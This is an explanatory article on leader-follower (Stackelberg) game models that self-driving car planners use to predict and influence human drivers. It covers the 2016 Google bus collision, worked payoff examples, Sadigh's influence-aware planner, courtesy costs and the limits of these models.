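# Leader-follower models of people in AI planning, and where they fail

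## Leaders, followers and best responses

In game theory, a leader-follower model, or Stackelberg model, describes two parties who act in turn. The leader moves or fixes a plan first. The follower sees this, takes it as given and does whatever is best for itself. Some AI planners (programs that choose what a robot or a self-driving car will do next) apply this model to the people around them, with the machine as leader and the person as follower. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues brought it into self-driving research in 2016, with a planner for a car that shares the road with a human driver. The model lets a machine act among people instead of waiting until everyone has gone past. But it relies on several assumptions about what people notice, want and do, and a planner can go wrong if any of them is false.

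### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016 a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, hit the side of a public bus. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the accident report that Google filed with the state. The car had moved over to the kerb to turn right at a red light, in a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped. When the light turned green, a few cars passed on its left. The Lexus then edged back towards the middle of the lane at less than 2 mph, while the bus came up from behind at about 15 mph. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and expected it to stop or slow down. About three seconds later the car hit it. There were no injuries.

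*Scenes from the streets* (Waymo, 2016), a monthly report from the Google project that later became Waymo, explains the move. The software had detected the approaching bus and "predicted that it would yield" because the car was in front. Google's guess was that the bus driver probably assumed the car would stay where it was, and footage from the bus fits that guess. In *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*, Pritchard (2016) reports that the driver's mouth opens in surprise at the impact. The footage also shows little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle ahead, a small gap for anyone to expect a car to enter.

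Google's account does not describe how the car's software chose its moves, so it is unclear whether the car was a Stackelberg planner. The reason Google gives, that the car was ahead, sounds more like a rule about right of way than a calculation of what the bus driver stood to gain. The prediction still matched the leader-follower assumption that the car pulls out and the bus driver sees this, accepts it as a fact, and brakes because braking is better than a collision.

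Waymo reports that engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations of it in a simulator, then changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield less often. This corrects the estimate of how a bus driver responds to a car that pulls out, but it doesn't show whether this driver had noticed the car pulling out at all. The car was moving at under 2 mph and covered less than three metres in three seconds, while the bus covered about twenty if its speed was steady.

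### Best responses and equilibria

Game theory describes a situation by listing the players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for each player in every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome meets that player's own objective. Below, m is the machine's move, r is the person's reply, U(m, r) is the machine's payoff and V(m, r) is the person's.

The person's best response to m is the reply r with the highest V(m, r), with m held fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player moves first and each player's move is a best response to the other's, so neither could gain by changing only their own move.

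A Stackelberg equilibrium gives up this symmetry. The leader works out the follower's best response to every move she could make, and then picks the move whose answer suits her best:

Choose m to maximise U(m, R(m)), where R(m) is the reply r that maximises V(m, r).

The leader's maximisation contains the follower's, which uses the follower's own payoffs. In a planner, R is the response model, the rule for what the person will do after each possible move by the machine. If R is wrong, the planner can solve the leader's maximisation correctly and still pick a terrible move.

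The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set out the model in 1934 in a book on competition between firms, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In the standard example, two firms sell the same product, and the leading firm decides how much to produce, knowing that its rival will observe the quantity and adjust to it.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives two conditions for the model to apply. The follower must see what the leader has committed to before he moves, and the leader's commitment must be absolute, meaning that she cannot drop an announced or visible plan later, even if she would then prefer to.

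Airport security comes fairly close to this, because a defender fixes a patrol schedule and an attacker can watch the patrols before deciding where to strike. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists deployed systems of this kind, including one at Los Angeles airport. A driver in traffic, by contrast, has a few seconds to work out what the leader has committed to.

### One merge, four outcomes

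Suppose a machine is trying to enter a lane just in front of a human driver. It can cut in or wait, and the human can brake or keep speed. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the machine's first and the human's second.

| | Human brakes | Human keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cuts in | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Machine waits | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |

Each side does best by going first, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If the machine waits and the human brakes anyway, both lose a little time unnecessarily.

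The game has two Nash equilibria in pure moves, meaning moves that a player chooses outright rather than at random. In one, the machine cuts in and the human brakes. The machine would drop from 3 to 0 by waiting instead, and the human would drop from 1 to −10 by keeping speed. In the other, the machine waits and the human keeps speed. The machine would drop from 1 to −10 by cutting in, and the human would drop from 3 to 2 by braking. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two will occur. In a third equilibrium both sides randomise, with the machine cutting in one time in twelve and the human braking eleven times in fourteen. They crash once in every 56 meetings on average, and the machine's average payoff is only about 0.2.

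Specifying who leads removes the ambiguity. Suppose the machine leads. If it cuts in, the human's best response is to brake (1 against −10), and the machine gets 3. If it waits, the human's best response is to keep speed (3 against 2), and the machine gets only 1, so it cuts in. Now suppose the human leads. If the human keeps speed, the machine's best response is to wait (1 against −10), and the human gets 3. If the human brakes, the machine cuts in and the human gets only 1, so the human keeps speed.

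If both act as leader, the machine cuts in, the human keeps speed, and each gets −10. Each has solved the game correctly, assuming the other is the follower. If both act as follower, the machine waits and the human brakes, so they delay each other, with payoffs of 0 and 2.

Stackelberg had already described the double-leader problem in markets. Wako and Ohta's *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* discusses what he called a Bowley duopoly, in which both firms try to lead and each wrongly assumes that the other will follow. In a simple market where the price falls steadily as the firms sell more, a leader whose rival does follow sells twice as much as the rival and earns twice the profit. If both firms sell the leader's quantity, the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. The bus collision has the same structure if Google's guess about the bus driver is right.

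### What commitment requires

In the merging game the leader's preferred outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, so leadership only selects between outcomes that could have occurred anyway. In other games, leadership can produce an outcome that simultaneous play would not. In an example that Conitzer uses, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, the leader's first, are (1, 1) for Up and Left, (3, 0) for Up and Right, (0, 0) for Down and Left, and (2, 1) for Down and Right. Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does, so in simultaneous play she chooses Up, he chooses Left, and each gets 1. If she can bind herself to Down, he will choose Right and she gets 2.

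Merely stating that she will play Down gains her nothing. Once he had settled on Right, she would switch to Up and collect 3. He can foresee this, so he chooses Left.

The merging machine's incentive to abandon its plan arises at a different point. It does best to merge once the human has braked, but if the human keeps coming, waiting is worth 1 to the machine and a crash −10, and no responsible engineer would build a car that merges anyway. A machine that will abandon the merge in that case has not committed to it. A human who counts on the emergency brake then has no reason to yield, so the feature that makes the machine safe also weakens its position as leader.

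Leading carries little risk when the other player really is a follower. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) points out that the leader can always commit to a move from a Nash equilibrium, and can often do better with another move. A machine that mistakenly believes it is the leader has no such guarantee, and in the merging game it can end up with −10, far below its payoff in any of the three equilibria.

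Several replies may be equally good for the follower, and the leader's payoff can depend on which one he picks. Bulinski and colleagues distinguish the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, from the weak one, in which he breaks them against her. Researchers mostly use the strong version.

Ties matter because an optimising leader tends to steer towards them. In Conitzer's game, the leader can commit to a lottery over her moves. If she plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still the follower's better reply, and her expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.49. She can keep raising the probability of Up until it reaches 0.5, where the follower is indifferent. She then gets 2.5 if he replies Right, but only 0.5 if he replies Left.

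Bulinski and colleagues proved that this fragility is typical. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment under the strong convention. That commitment is either one definite move, to which the follower has only one best response, or a lottery over moves, to which the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. Cutting in at the merge is a definite move, and it is the safer kind of commitment because the human prefers braking by 11 points. A planner that can fine-tune its commitment until the person is only just willing to give way has no such margin, so a small error about the person can greatly reduce its payoff.

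### Replies that are only probably best

Laboratory experiments gave economists reason to look for a looser model than best response. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) discusses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing sum or to pass it across. In the theoretical solution, found by reasoning backwards from the last turn as in a leader-follower game, the first player takes the money at once, but fewer than one in ten people do so.

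Quantal response is a response model in which better replies are likelier but worse ones still occur. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium theory on it, in which all players choose noisily and expect the others to do the same. In the most common version, the logit form, the probability of a reply is proportional to exp(λ × its value):

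P(r | m) = exp(λ V(m, r)) / Σ exp(λ V(m, r′)), with the sum taken over all possible replies r′.

The number λ (lambda) sets the precision. At λ = 0 every reply is equally likely, and as λ grows the person gets closer to always giving the best response. Roboticists often call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality. A planner can apply the formula to the person alone and keep the rest of the leader-follower structure. It then maximises its average payoff over the person's possible replies instead of its payoff against a single reply.

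Goeree and colleagues use λ = 0.2 as one of two values to illustrate the curve. At that value in the merging game, the human keeps speed after the machine cuts in with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2 × 11)), or about 10%. The machine's expected payoff from cutting in falls from 3 to about 1.7, still well above the 0.55 it can expect from waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice only when λ drops below about 0.13, at which point the human fails to brake nearly one time in five.

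The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which is reasonable in many settings, but on the road it can make an aggressive move look safer when the possible crash is worse. If the loss from a crash rises from 10 to 100 for both sides and λ stays at 0.2, the predicted chance that the human keeps speed falls from 10% to about two in a billion, and the expected payoff from cutting in climbs back to almost exactly 3. This may be a fair picture of a driver who is weighing the options imperfectly. It does not fit a driver who is looking at a phone, whose chance of missing the car does not depend on how bad the crash would be.

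### The six premises

A planner that treats a person as a best-responding follower relies on six premises. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The machine will carry out its plan. If the car gives up the merge whenever the human keeps speed, a driver who has worked this out can keep speed and collect 3.

2. The person sees or predicts the plan. Otherwise the two sides are in effect moving simultaneously, and the merge has more than one equilibrium again.

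3. The person takes the plan as fixed. A driver can see a car edging out perfectly well and still believe that it will stop if he holds his course. He is then trying to lead.

4. The person picks the best reply. Where this fails at the merge, the machine gets −10 instead of 3, so even rare lapses weigh heavily in the average.

5. The machine knows the person's objective. The planner derives the reply from V, so a wrong V can produce a wrong prediction even about a perfectly rational person. A bus driver with standing passengers may find hard braking much more costly than the table allows.

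6. The person will reply in the same way next time. Someone who has braked for a dozen pushy machines may decide not to brake for the next one, and a response model that engineers fitted to the first dozen meetings will not predict the change.

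## How a self-driving car plans with a driver as follower

### The frozen robot

The simplest way for a car to plan around other drivers is to predict where each of them will be over the next few seconds and avoid those places. Sadigh's Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), lists the usual prediction methods of the time. Some planners assumed the other car would hold its speed, some that it would follow one of a few known paths, and some that it could move anywhere within set bounds. All of these methods assume the driver doesn't react to other cars, so nothing the self-driving car does can change the prediction.

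In dense traffic, a planner of this kind may find no gap. If it predicts that closely spaced cars in the next lane will all hold their speed, it also predicts that every merge will end in a collision, so the car waits. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars that never get to merge on a highway or that get stuck at a four-way stop. Roboticists call this the frozen or freezing robot problem, and it also occurs off the road. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives the example of a robot that helps someone dress but is so cautious that it treats all the space near the person as unsafe and doesn't move. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) cites Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on "unfreezing" robots in dense crowds.

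People can merge into dense traffic because other drivers make room once someone starts to move over. These methods leave that reaction out, so more accurate predictions of the same kind would not help much.

### Why not solve the whole game?

Dragan starts by formulating the encounter between car and driver as a game, since each one's behaviour can depend on the other's. Both act on the state of the road, and each has a reward (a payoff collected at every moment) that the other may not know. Dragan gives three reasons not to model the person as someone who solves this game.

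The first reason is that the computation is intractable. Sadigh adds that it is prohibitive even when positions and actions come in discrete steps, and that no method was known for the continuous positions and actions of real cars. The second is that a game between players with different rewards has many equilibria, so even a complete list of them would not show which one the person is using. The merging game above had three, with only two moves per player. Dragan's third reason is that people do not make everyday decisions by solving games, which would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power and a single equilibrium.

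The third reason against using the full game also applies to whatever replaces it, because a driver who doesn't compute equilibria may not compute best responses either. Best responses are much easier to compute, but it takes experiments to find out how well they describe what drivers do.

Dragan's group tried several simplifications. In one, the robot planned as if the person shared its reward and would follow the best joint plan. In an online experiment, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot partner. The teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each target the person reached than when it kept its original plan. A car and the driver in the next lane are not on the same team, so for driving, Dragan and colleagues modelled the person as a Stackelberg follower with a separate reward.

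### Learning what the driver wants

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this assumption, and Sadigh's dissertation sets it out in detail. To use it, the planner needs V, the driver's payoff. Sadigh adds up a reward over a short horizon of N time steps, and the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

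v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅

The five features measure how close the driver's car is to the edge of the road, how close it is to the middle of the lane, how far its speed is from the limit, how well it lines up with the road, and how close it is to the self-driving car. The last feature is a bell-shaped function stretched along the self-driving car's direction of travel, so being ten metres behind that car counts for more than being ten metres to its side.

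The researchers wrote the features by hand and learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a person's goals from their behavior. One person drove in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. Sadigh assumed this driver chose among sequences of actions by the logit form of quantal response, with the precision λ absorbed into the weights. The algorithm searches for the weights w that make the recorded driving most probable. For example, if the driver often accepts small gaps to keep up speed, the algorithm gives speed a high weight relative to distance.

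However, the car's planning ignores the noise in the driver's choices and uses only the driver's single best reply. Sadigh names planning with a probabilistic model of the driver as a next step. The data are also limited, since the weights come from one person in a simulator rather than from recorded traffic.

### The driver's reply and the car's plan

The plan m is a sequence of N steering and acceleration commands, and the reply r is a sequence of the same length. With U as the car's total reward and x as the current state of the road (the cars' positions, headings and speeds), the planner solves the same problem as the leader in the merging game, with whole sequences in place of single moves:

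m* = the plan m that maximises U(x, m, R(x, m))

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. In feedback play, each player instead reacts to the current situation at every step.

In this formula, R is the driver's best response to commands the car has not yet carried out. Sadigh first makes the weaker assumption that the driver extrapolates from what the car has done so far and responds optimally to that extrapolation. She then sets the extrapolation equal to the car's true plan, arguing that the horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate well. The driver in the model therefore knows the car's next N steps. Sadigh accepts that this model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios" and offers it as a hypothesis about day-to-day driving.

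### Climbing the gradient

To find m*, the planner starts with a candidate plan and works out how U would change if each command were slightly larger or smaller. The total derivative gives the answer:

dU/dm = ∂U/∂m + (∂U/∂r)(dR/dm)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan while the driver's behaviour stays the same. The second, the influence term, multiplies the shift in the driver's reply, dR/dm, by the value of that shift to the car, ∂U/∂r. Influence here means a change in a person's behaviour that the machine's plan relies on and that the machine chooses its actions to produce. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle has only the first term.

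There is no ready formula for R, because each reply is itself the result of a maximisation. Sadigh gets its derivative by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best reply, V is at the top of a hill, so its slope with respect to r is zero. If the car's plan changes slightly, the driver moves to the new top, where the slope is zero again. Differentiating this condition gives

dR/dm = −(∂²V/∂r²)⁻¹ (∂²V/∂r∂m)

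The mixed derivative on the right measures how much a change in the car's plan alters the driver's incentive to adjust. The inverted derivative measures how sharply V falls on either side of the driver's best reply. When V falls sharply, as it does for a driver who strongly wants to keep a certain speed, the driver reacts less to the same change in the car's plan.

Suppose the car moves a fraction a of its width across the lane line, and the driver behind chooses a speed s in metres per second. The driver's payoff is V = −½(s − 30)² − 10as, so the driver likes to travel at 30 but dislikes speed more the further the car intrudes. The driver's best reply is s = 30 − 10a, so dR/dm is −10. The car's payoff is U = −s − 8a², so the car gains when the driver slows down and loses by straddling the line. The direct term is −16a, which is never positive, so a planner with only this term stays in its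 lane. The influence term is (−1)(−10) = 10. The two terms sum to zero at a = 0.625, where the driver slows to 23.75 and the car's payoff is about −26.9, compared with −30 if it had stayed in its lane. If the driver hasn't noticed the car and continues at 30, the car's payoff is about −33.1.

The real planner makes this calculation for every command in the sequence at once, with matrices in place of single numbers. Sadigh uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the objective's curvature as it searches, and reports that the planner runs in close to real time. The planner has to solve the driver's problem again each time it evaluates a new plan.

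The search is local. The derivative shows that a driver will brake a little harder if the car edges over a little further, but not that the driver may switch to a completely different reply, such as speeding up to close the gap. The formula also requires V to be smooth and the driver to have room to adjust in both directions, which a driver already braking as hard as possible does not have.

### One step, then a new plan

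The car carries out only the first command of its plan. It then observes where everyone is and computes a new plan for the next N steps, a procedure called model predictive control. This keeps the computation short and stops errors in the predicted positions from building up. If the driver did not brake as expected, the next plan starts from the driver's actual position and speed.

But the new plan uses the same V, so the planner will again predict that the driver brakes at the next step, even if the driver has just shown no sign of doing so. Replanning is also hard to reconcile with the idea of commitment, because the driver in the model takes the whole plan as fixed, while the car can discard everything after the first command.

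### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

Sadigh and colleagues report three manoeuvres. The car merged in front of a driver, who then slowed down. It blocked two lanes, so the driver behind moved to a third. At a junction it backed up slightly, and the driver went first. The researchers wrote no rules for signalling, and the model does not include communication.

The car backs up because of the collision feature in the driver's reward. If the car's reward is higher when the driver crosses first, the planner searches for a change in the car's position that makes crossing more attractive to the driver. Backing up increases the distance between them, which reduces the driver's collision penalty for crossing. The planner calculates only this effect, though the move may look like a polite gesture to a person.

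In these demonstrations, the researchers specified the effect they wanted, and the optimisation found the manoeuvre to produce it. In the first, Sadigh added the negative of the driver's squared speed to the car's reward, so slowing the driver down directly increased the reward. A car rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly can also influence other drivers, because it can gain by making them yield. On a poster about the planner, Sadigh and colleagues compare a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind them with a car that merges ahead because it expects the driver to brake.

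### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh's dissertation reports a test of whether real people would respond as the planner expected. The ten participants, two women and eight men, had all held a driving licence for at least two years. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in a two-dimensional simulator that showed the road from above.

In the control condition, the self-driving car's reward favoured speed and penalised collisions, much like the reward learned from the human driver. In the experimental conditions, the researchers added a term that rewarded the desired effect on the participant.

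| Desired effect | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Squared speed | Lower than in control, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left or right | Sideways position | Differed by condition, F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses the junction first | Order of crossing | Driver went first more often than in control, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

In the second scenario, participants drove further toward whichever side the reward favoured than they did in the control condition. Sadigh also plotted their driving against that of a simulated driver who matched the planner's model exactly. The participants moved in the predicted direction but did not follow the simulated driver's curve.

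The effects are clear. The second number in each F statistic is large because the experiment measured the same ten people repeatedly. The experiment is less informative about the leader-follower model. Dragan describes the baseline as a car that treats the person as an obstacle, but in the dissertation's account the two conditions differ in the car's reward. People would probably also have slowed down for a car scripted to cut in front of them. A direct test would give two cars the same reward but different models of the driver, then compare how well each model predicted what people did.

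Sadigh acknowledges that the experiments used a simple simulator with a single human driver, and that a car on a real road would need a longer planning horizon and more work on safety. A laboratory session also can't show whether drivers would keep yielding to cars like this if they met them every day.

### Testing a driver by edging in

The first version of the planner used the same weights for everyone. The dissertation and the 2018 paper also describe a version that estimates what sort of driver it is dealing with. It keeps a belief b(θ), which assigns a probability to each driver type θ, and updates this after every observed reply:

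new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(r | x, m, θ)

If an attentive driver would very likely have braked and this one did not, the car lowers its estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive. Sadigh and colleagues also reward the car for learning about the driver, by adding a term to its ordinary reward for the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the belief is. Some actions then become worthwhile because different types of driver would respond to them differently. For example, the car edges into the next lane, then completes the merge if the driver makes room and returns to its own lane if not. The researchers report that this kind of probing identified drivers' types significantly better than passive observation did.

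The model of a distracted driver is questionable. Sadigh built it by reducing the learned weight on avoiding collisions, so the "distracted" driver still responds to the car's entire plan but puts less weight on avoiding a collision. That driver will react if the danger is great enough, but someone looking at a phone will not, and edging further into that person's lane only adds to the risk.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

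A planner that maximises only its own car's payoff will cut in whenever it predicts that the other driver will brake enough to make this worthwhile. Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Dragan, call this selfish in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). They argue that earlier planners were just as selfish but did little harm because their cars stayed out of everyone's way. Once planners took people's reactions into account, cars started to cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first.

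Sun and colleagues keep the leader-follower model and change what the leader optimises. They work with costs, which the car minimises:

C = C_self + k × max{0, C_driver − C_alt}

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_driver is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation, and k is the weight on courtesy. The courtesy term penalizes the car for making the driver worse off than in the alternative, but does not reward it for making the driver better off. Penalizing the car for the driver's entire cost would include delays it had not caused, and Sun and colleagues expect that this could make the car too conservative.

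In the merging game above, the human gets 3 if the machine waits and 1 if the machine cuts in and the human brakes, so the inconvenience is 2. With the courtesy charge, the machine gets 3 − 2k from cutting in and 1 from waiting, so it will cut in only if k is less than 1.

The result depends on the choice of alternative. Sun and colleagues consider three: the car is not on the road, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on as it was. In a simple lane change, the car behaves the same way under all three. The results differ when a human driver wants to turn right and the car is approaching from the left. If the alternative is carrying on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car goes first without causing extra inconvenience. Under the other two, it slows down and lets the driver turn. Choosing the alternative is therefore partly a decision about who is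 entitled to the space.

Sun and colleagues ran simulations at one-tenth scale, in which the car planned one second ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. When the human driver was going 0.85 metres per second, a selfish car merged into a small gap in front, and the driver braked. As k rose, the car left more room, until the driver could hold a steady speed. When the driver was going 0.9 metres per second, a courteous car merged behind instead. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane while a human driver approached from the other direction. With a high enough k, the car backed up to block a third vehicle behind it until the driver had passed. The car was courteous only to that driver, and Sun and colleagues concede that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads.

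They also looked for courtesy in human driving. From camera recordings of Interstate 80 in California, they took 153 lane changes to the left, used 100 to learn a cost function, and kept 53 for testing. They learned the function once with the courtesy term and once without. An extra term usually improves the fit to the training data, so the test on the other 53 matters more. In that test, the version with courtesy produced paths significantly closer to those people had driven. This suggests that drivers take some account of the person they are merging in front of. It doesn't show how considerate a machine should be, and Sun and colleagues say that k is hard to set.

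The courtesy term addresses the objection that the car is selfish, but it relies on the same prediction of how the driver will respond. Sun and colleagues cite the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, yet the driver in their planner still gives a best response. If the real driver has not seen the car, the planner may apply a small penalty for light braking when the actual result is a collision.

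### Rearranging a whole road

The method can also serve aims unrelated to the car's own journey. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) proposed using it to group automated cars together in traffic. Automated cars can follow one another closely in a platoon only if there are no human drivers between them, so they would get human drivers to change lanes, slow down or speed up.

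Suppose a share α of the cars in a lane are automated. Let L be the length of a car, h the normal gap and g the shorter gap that an automated car can leave behind another automated one. If the cars are in random order, the chance that two neighbours are both automated is α², so the average length of road per car is

L + α²g + (1 − α²)h

If all the automated cars in the lane are grouped together, α replaces α², and the average falls. Lazar and colleagues proved that when cars within each lane are in random order, the best arrangement mixes automated and human-driven cars in at most one lane.

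They also proved that going from the worst allocation of lanes to the best possible arrangement of cars can at most double a road's capacity. The gain approaches that limit only as the length of cars and the gaps within platoons shrink to zero. With 5-metre cars, normal gaps of 25 metres and platoon gaps of 5 metres, their formula gives a maximum gain of about 27%. On a three-lane road whose lanes are already allocated optimally, putting the cars in the best order adds at most about 8%.

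Lazar and colleagues plan the individual manoeuvres with the planner of Sadigh and colleagues and state that it is a Stackelberg approximation. Without this approximation, the car would reason about the driver, who reasons about the car, and so on without end. Each automated car is paired with one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, because the nested optimisation is too slow to include more drivers. For example, a car might slow down in front of a driver, expecting the driver to become impatient and change lanes. The courtesy term penalises this sort of inconvenience, but here the car uses it to get people to move.

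*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview by Sadigh, extends the idea to entire road networks. A planner chooses routes for the automated cars, and human drivers respond by taking whichever route is quickest for them. In traffic simulations, average delay was four times as high in the worst equilibrium with selfish automated cars as in the best one where some of them take longer routes. Because this compares a worst case with a best case, it doesn't show what a typical city would gain.

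### The method by 2025

Stackelberg models have since become a standard tool in research on self-driving cars. In their survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) describe the use of these models on highways as early work and list them among the usual models for merging from a slip road, for roundabouts and for overtaking in races between automated cars. For junctions without traffic lights, they point to alternatives, including models in which drivers are uncertain about each other's aims and "level-k" models, in which people think only a limited number of steps ahead.

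The choice of model often depends on the type of road, but the same road can have one driver who will yield, another who wants to go first and a third who isn't paying attention. A compliant follower is an especially poor model of a racing opponent, who can gain by blocking and so has a reason to try to change the leader's plan. Sadigh excluded such adversarial encounters from the original model.

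## Whether the person sees the plan and takes it as fixed

The 2016 planner assumes the driver knows the car's next few moves and accepts them as settled. A real driver may not have looked at the car at all, or may have seen it edging over and concluded that it will back off if nobody lets it in. Both drivers keep their speed, so at first the merging car can't tell them apart. Moving over further might persuade the driver who expects it to back off to make room, but not the one who hasn't looked.

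The merging game shows how much inattention a leader can tolerate. Let q be the probability that the driver fails to see the machine cut in and keeps speed. Cutting in is then worth 3(1 − q) − 10q, or 3 − 13q, to the machine. Waiting is worth 1, because the driver keeps speed whether or not he has noticed anything. Cutting in is better only if q is below 2/13, about 15%. If a crash costs the machine 100 instead of 10, the limit falls to 2/103, about 2%. The logit formula gave the opposite result because it assumes the driver has seen the danger.

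A driver who has seen the machine gets 1 if he brakes. If he keeps his speed, he gets 3 if the machine backs off and −10 if it doesn't, so keeping his speed is better on average when he is more than 11/13 (about 85%) sure that the machine will back off. He would rarely be that sure about a stranger, but he could easily be that sure about a car known to brake for anything in its way.

### Foreseeing a plan and reacting to moves

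With an open-loop plan, the modelled driver gets the car's whole sequence of moves at the start and chooses a whole sequence in reply. The longer the plan, the more foresight this requires of the driver. In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues put the horizon of the 2016 planner at half a second. A car at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, and another driver can predict its path that far fairly well from its speed and heading. But Stefansson and colleagues allow three seconds for a lane change, so a half-second plan covers a sixth of one. If the plan covers the whole manoeuvre, the modelled driver knows where the car will be in three seconds before it has left its lane. Stefansson and colleagues warn that this assumption can make the car overconfident over long horizons.

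In feedback play, each side expects the other to keep reacting to the current situation. A feedback model and an open-loop model can therefore make opposite predictions about the same driver with the same payoffs. Suppose a car merges in two steps, first edging over and then completing the move. An open-loop driver knows at the start that the second step is coming, so he brakes at once. A feedback driver sees only the edging and considers what the car will do next from wherever the two of them end up. If he can draw level with the car by keeping his speed for one step, the car's best move will then be to drop back, so he keeps his speed.

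### A collision and an emergency stop

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner built around this difference. Sadigh and Dragan, who had developed the 2016 planner, also worked on this one. Fisac and colleagues argue that the 2016 planner merely reverses the roles in earlier planners, so that the driver does all the adapting and never tries to influence the car. The driver also has to observe or exactly predict the car's path, which they call "hardly realistic" except over very short horizons.

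Their planner has two layers. The tactical layer plans the next half-second in steps of 0.1 seconds, with a detailed model of how the cars move. The strategic layer looks five seconds ahead in steps of half a second, with a much simpler model of motion, and treats the encounter as a feedback game. It works backwards from the last step. For every state s and every move m by the car, it calculates how likely each reply r is under the logit formula, and then the value of the move to the car:

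Q(s, m) = the average over r of [u(s, m, r) + W(s′)]

Here u is the car's reward for the step, s′ is the resulting state, and W(s′) is the already computed value of the car's best move from s′. The tactical layer adds W to the reward for its short plan, which favours plans that lead to positions from which the next five seconds should go well.

The method requires a lot of computation. The simpler version tracks the self-driving car's sideways position and the distance and speed difference between the two cars, on a grid of about 74,000 states. A version in which the human can also change lanes has about 227,000 states. Fisac and colleagues solved both versions in advance and stored the values in a table. They considered only one human driver, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

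They tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated human driver who accurately predicted the self-driving car's path for the next half-second. In the hard merge, the car started behind the human in the right lane and had to get in front of the human in the left lane. It overtook the human both with the tactical layer alone and with both layers, but it merged only with both.

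These runs left out the influence term, the part of the 2016 calculation that accounts for how each small change in the car's plan changes the driver's response. Instead, the planner alternated between improving the car's plan against a fixed prediction of the driver and updating that prediction. When Fisac and colleagues put the influence term back, both versions of the two-layer car tried to merge before they had finished overtaking, and hit the human's car. The term made the simpler version similarly aggressive in an overtaking test, but had no effect in other situations.

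To check whether a longer horizon alone could explain the two-layer planner's success, Fisac and colleagues removed the strategic layer, extended the tactical plan to two seconds and started the search from several different paths. The resulting planner was too slow for real time, and the car still failed to overtake. They then put the car behind a driver who held a constant 24 metres per second on a road where 30 was normal. The car braked abruptly to avoid a collision and stayed behind. At every step, it had predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. Fisac and colleagues concluded that the planner had "the wrong information structure", because it assumed that the driver knew the car's path seconds in advance.

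The evidence is a handful of simulated encounters with no human participants. The emergency stop fits the diagnosis well. The collision is harder to interpret, because the simulated driver did foresee the next half-second, which was the full length of the tactical plan. The driver's inability to see the plan may therefore not fully explain the collision. The influence term also relies on a local estimate of how the driver's best reply will shift, and that estimate can be wrong even if the driver sees the whole plan.

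The feedback game still has a leader and a follower. In each strategic step, the car moves first and the driver sees that move before responding. The planner therefore has to assume that the driver notices what the car is doing now, but no longer that the driver knows what it will do in three seconds. The change does not make the car gentler. In the overtaking test, the more detailed version first drove up close behind the human driver to pressure them into changing lanes, and went around only when that failed.

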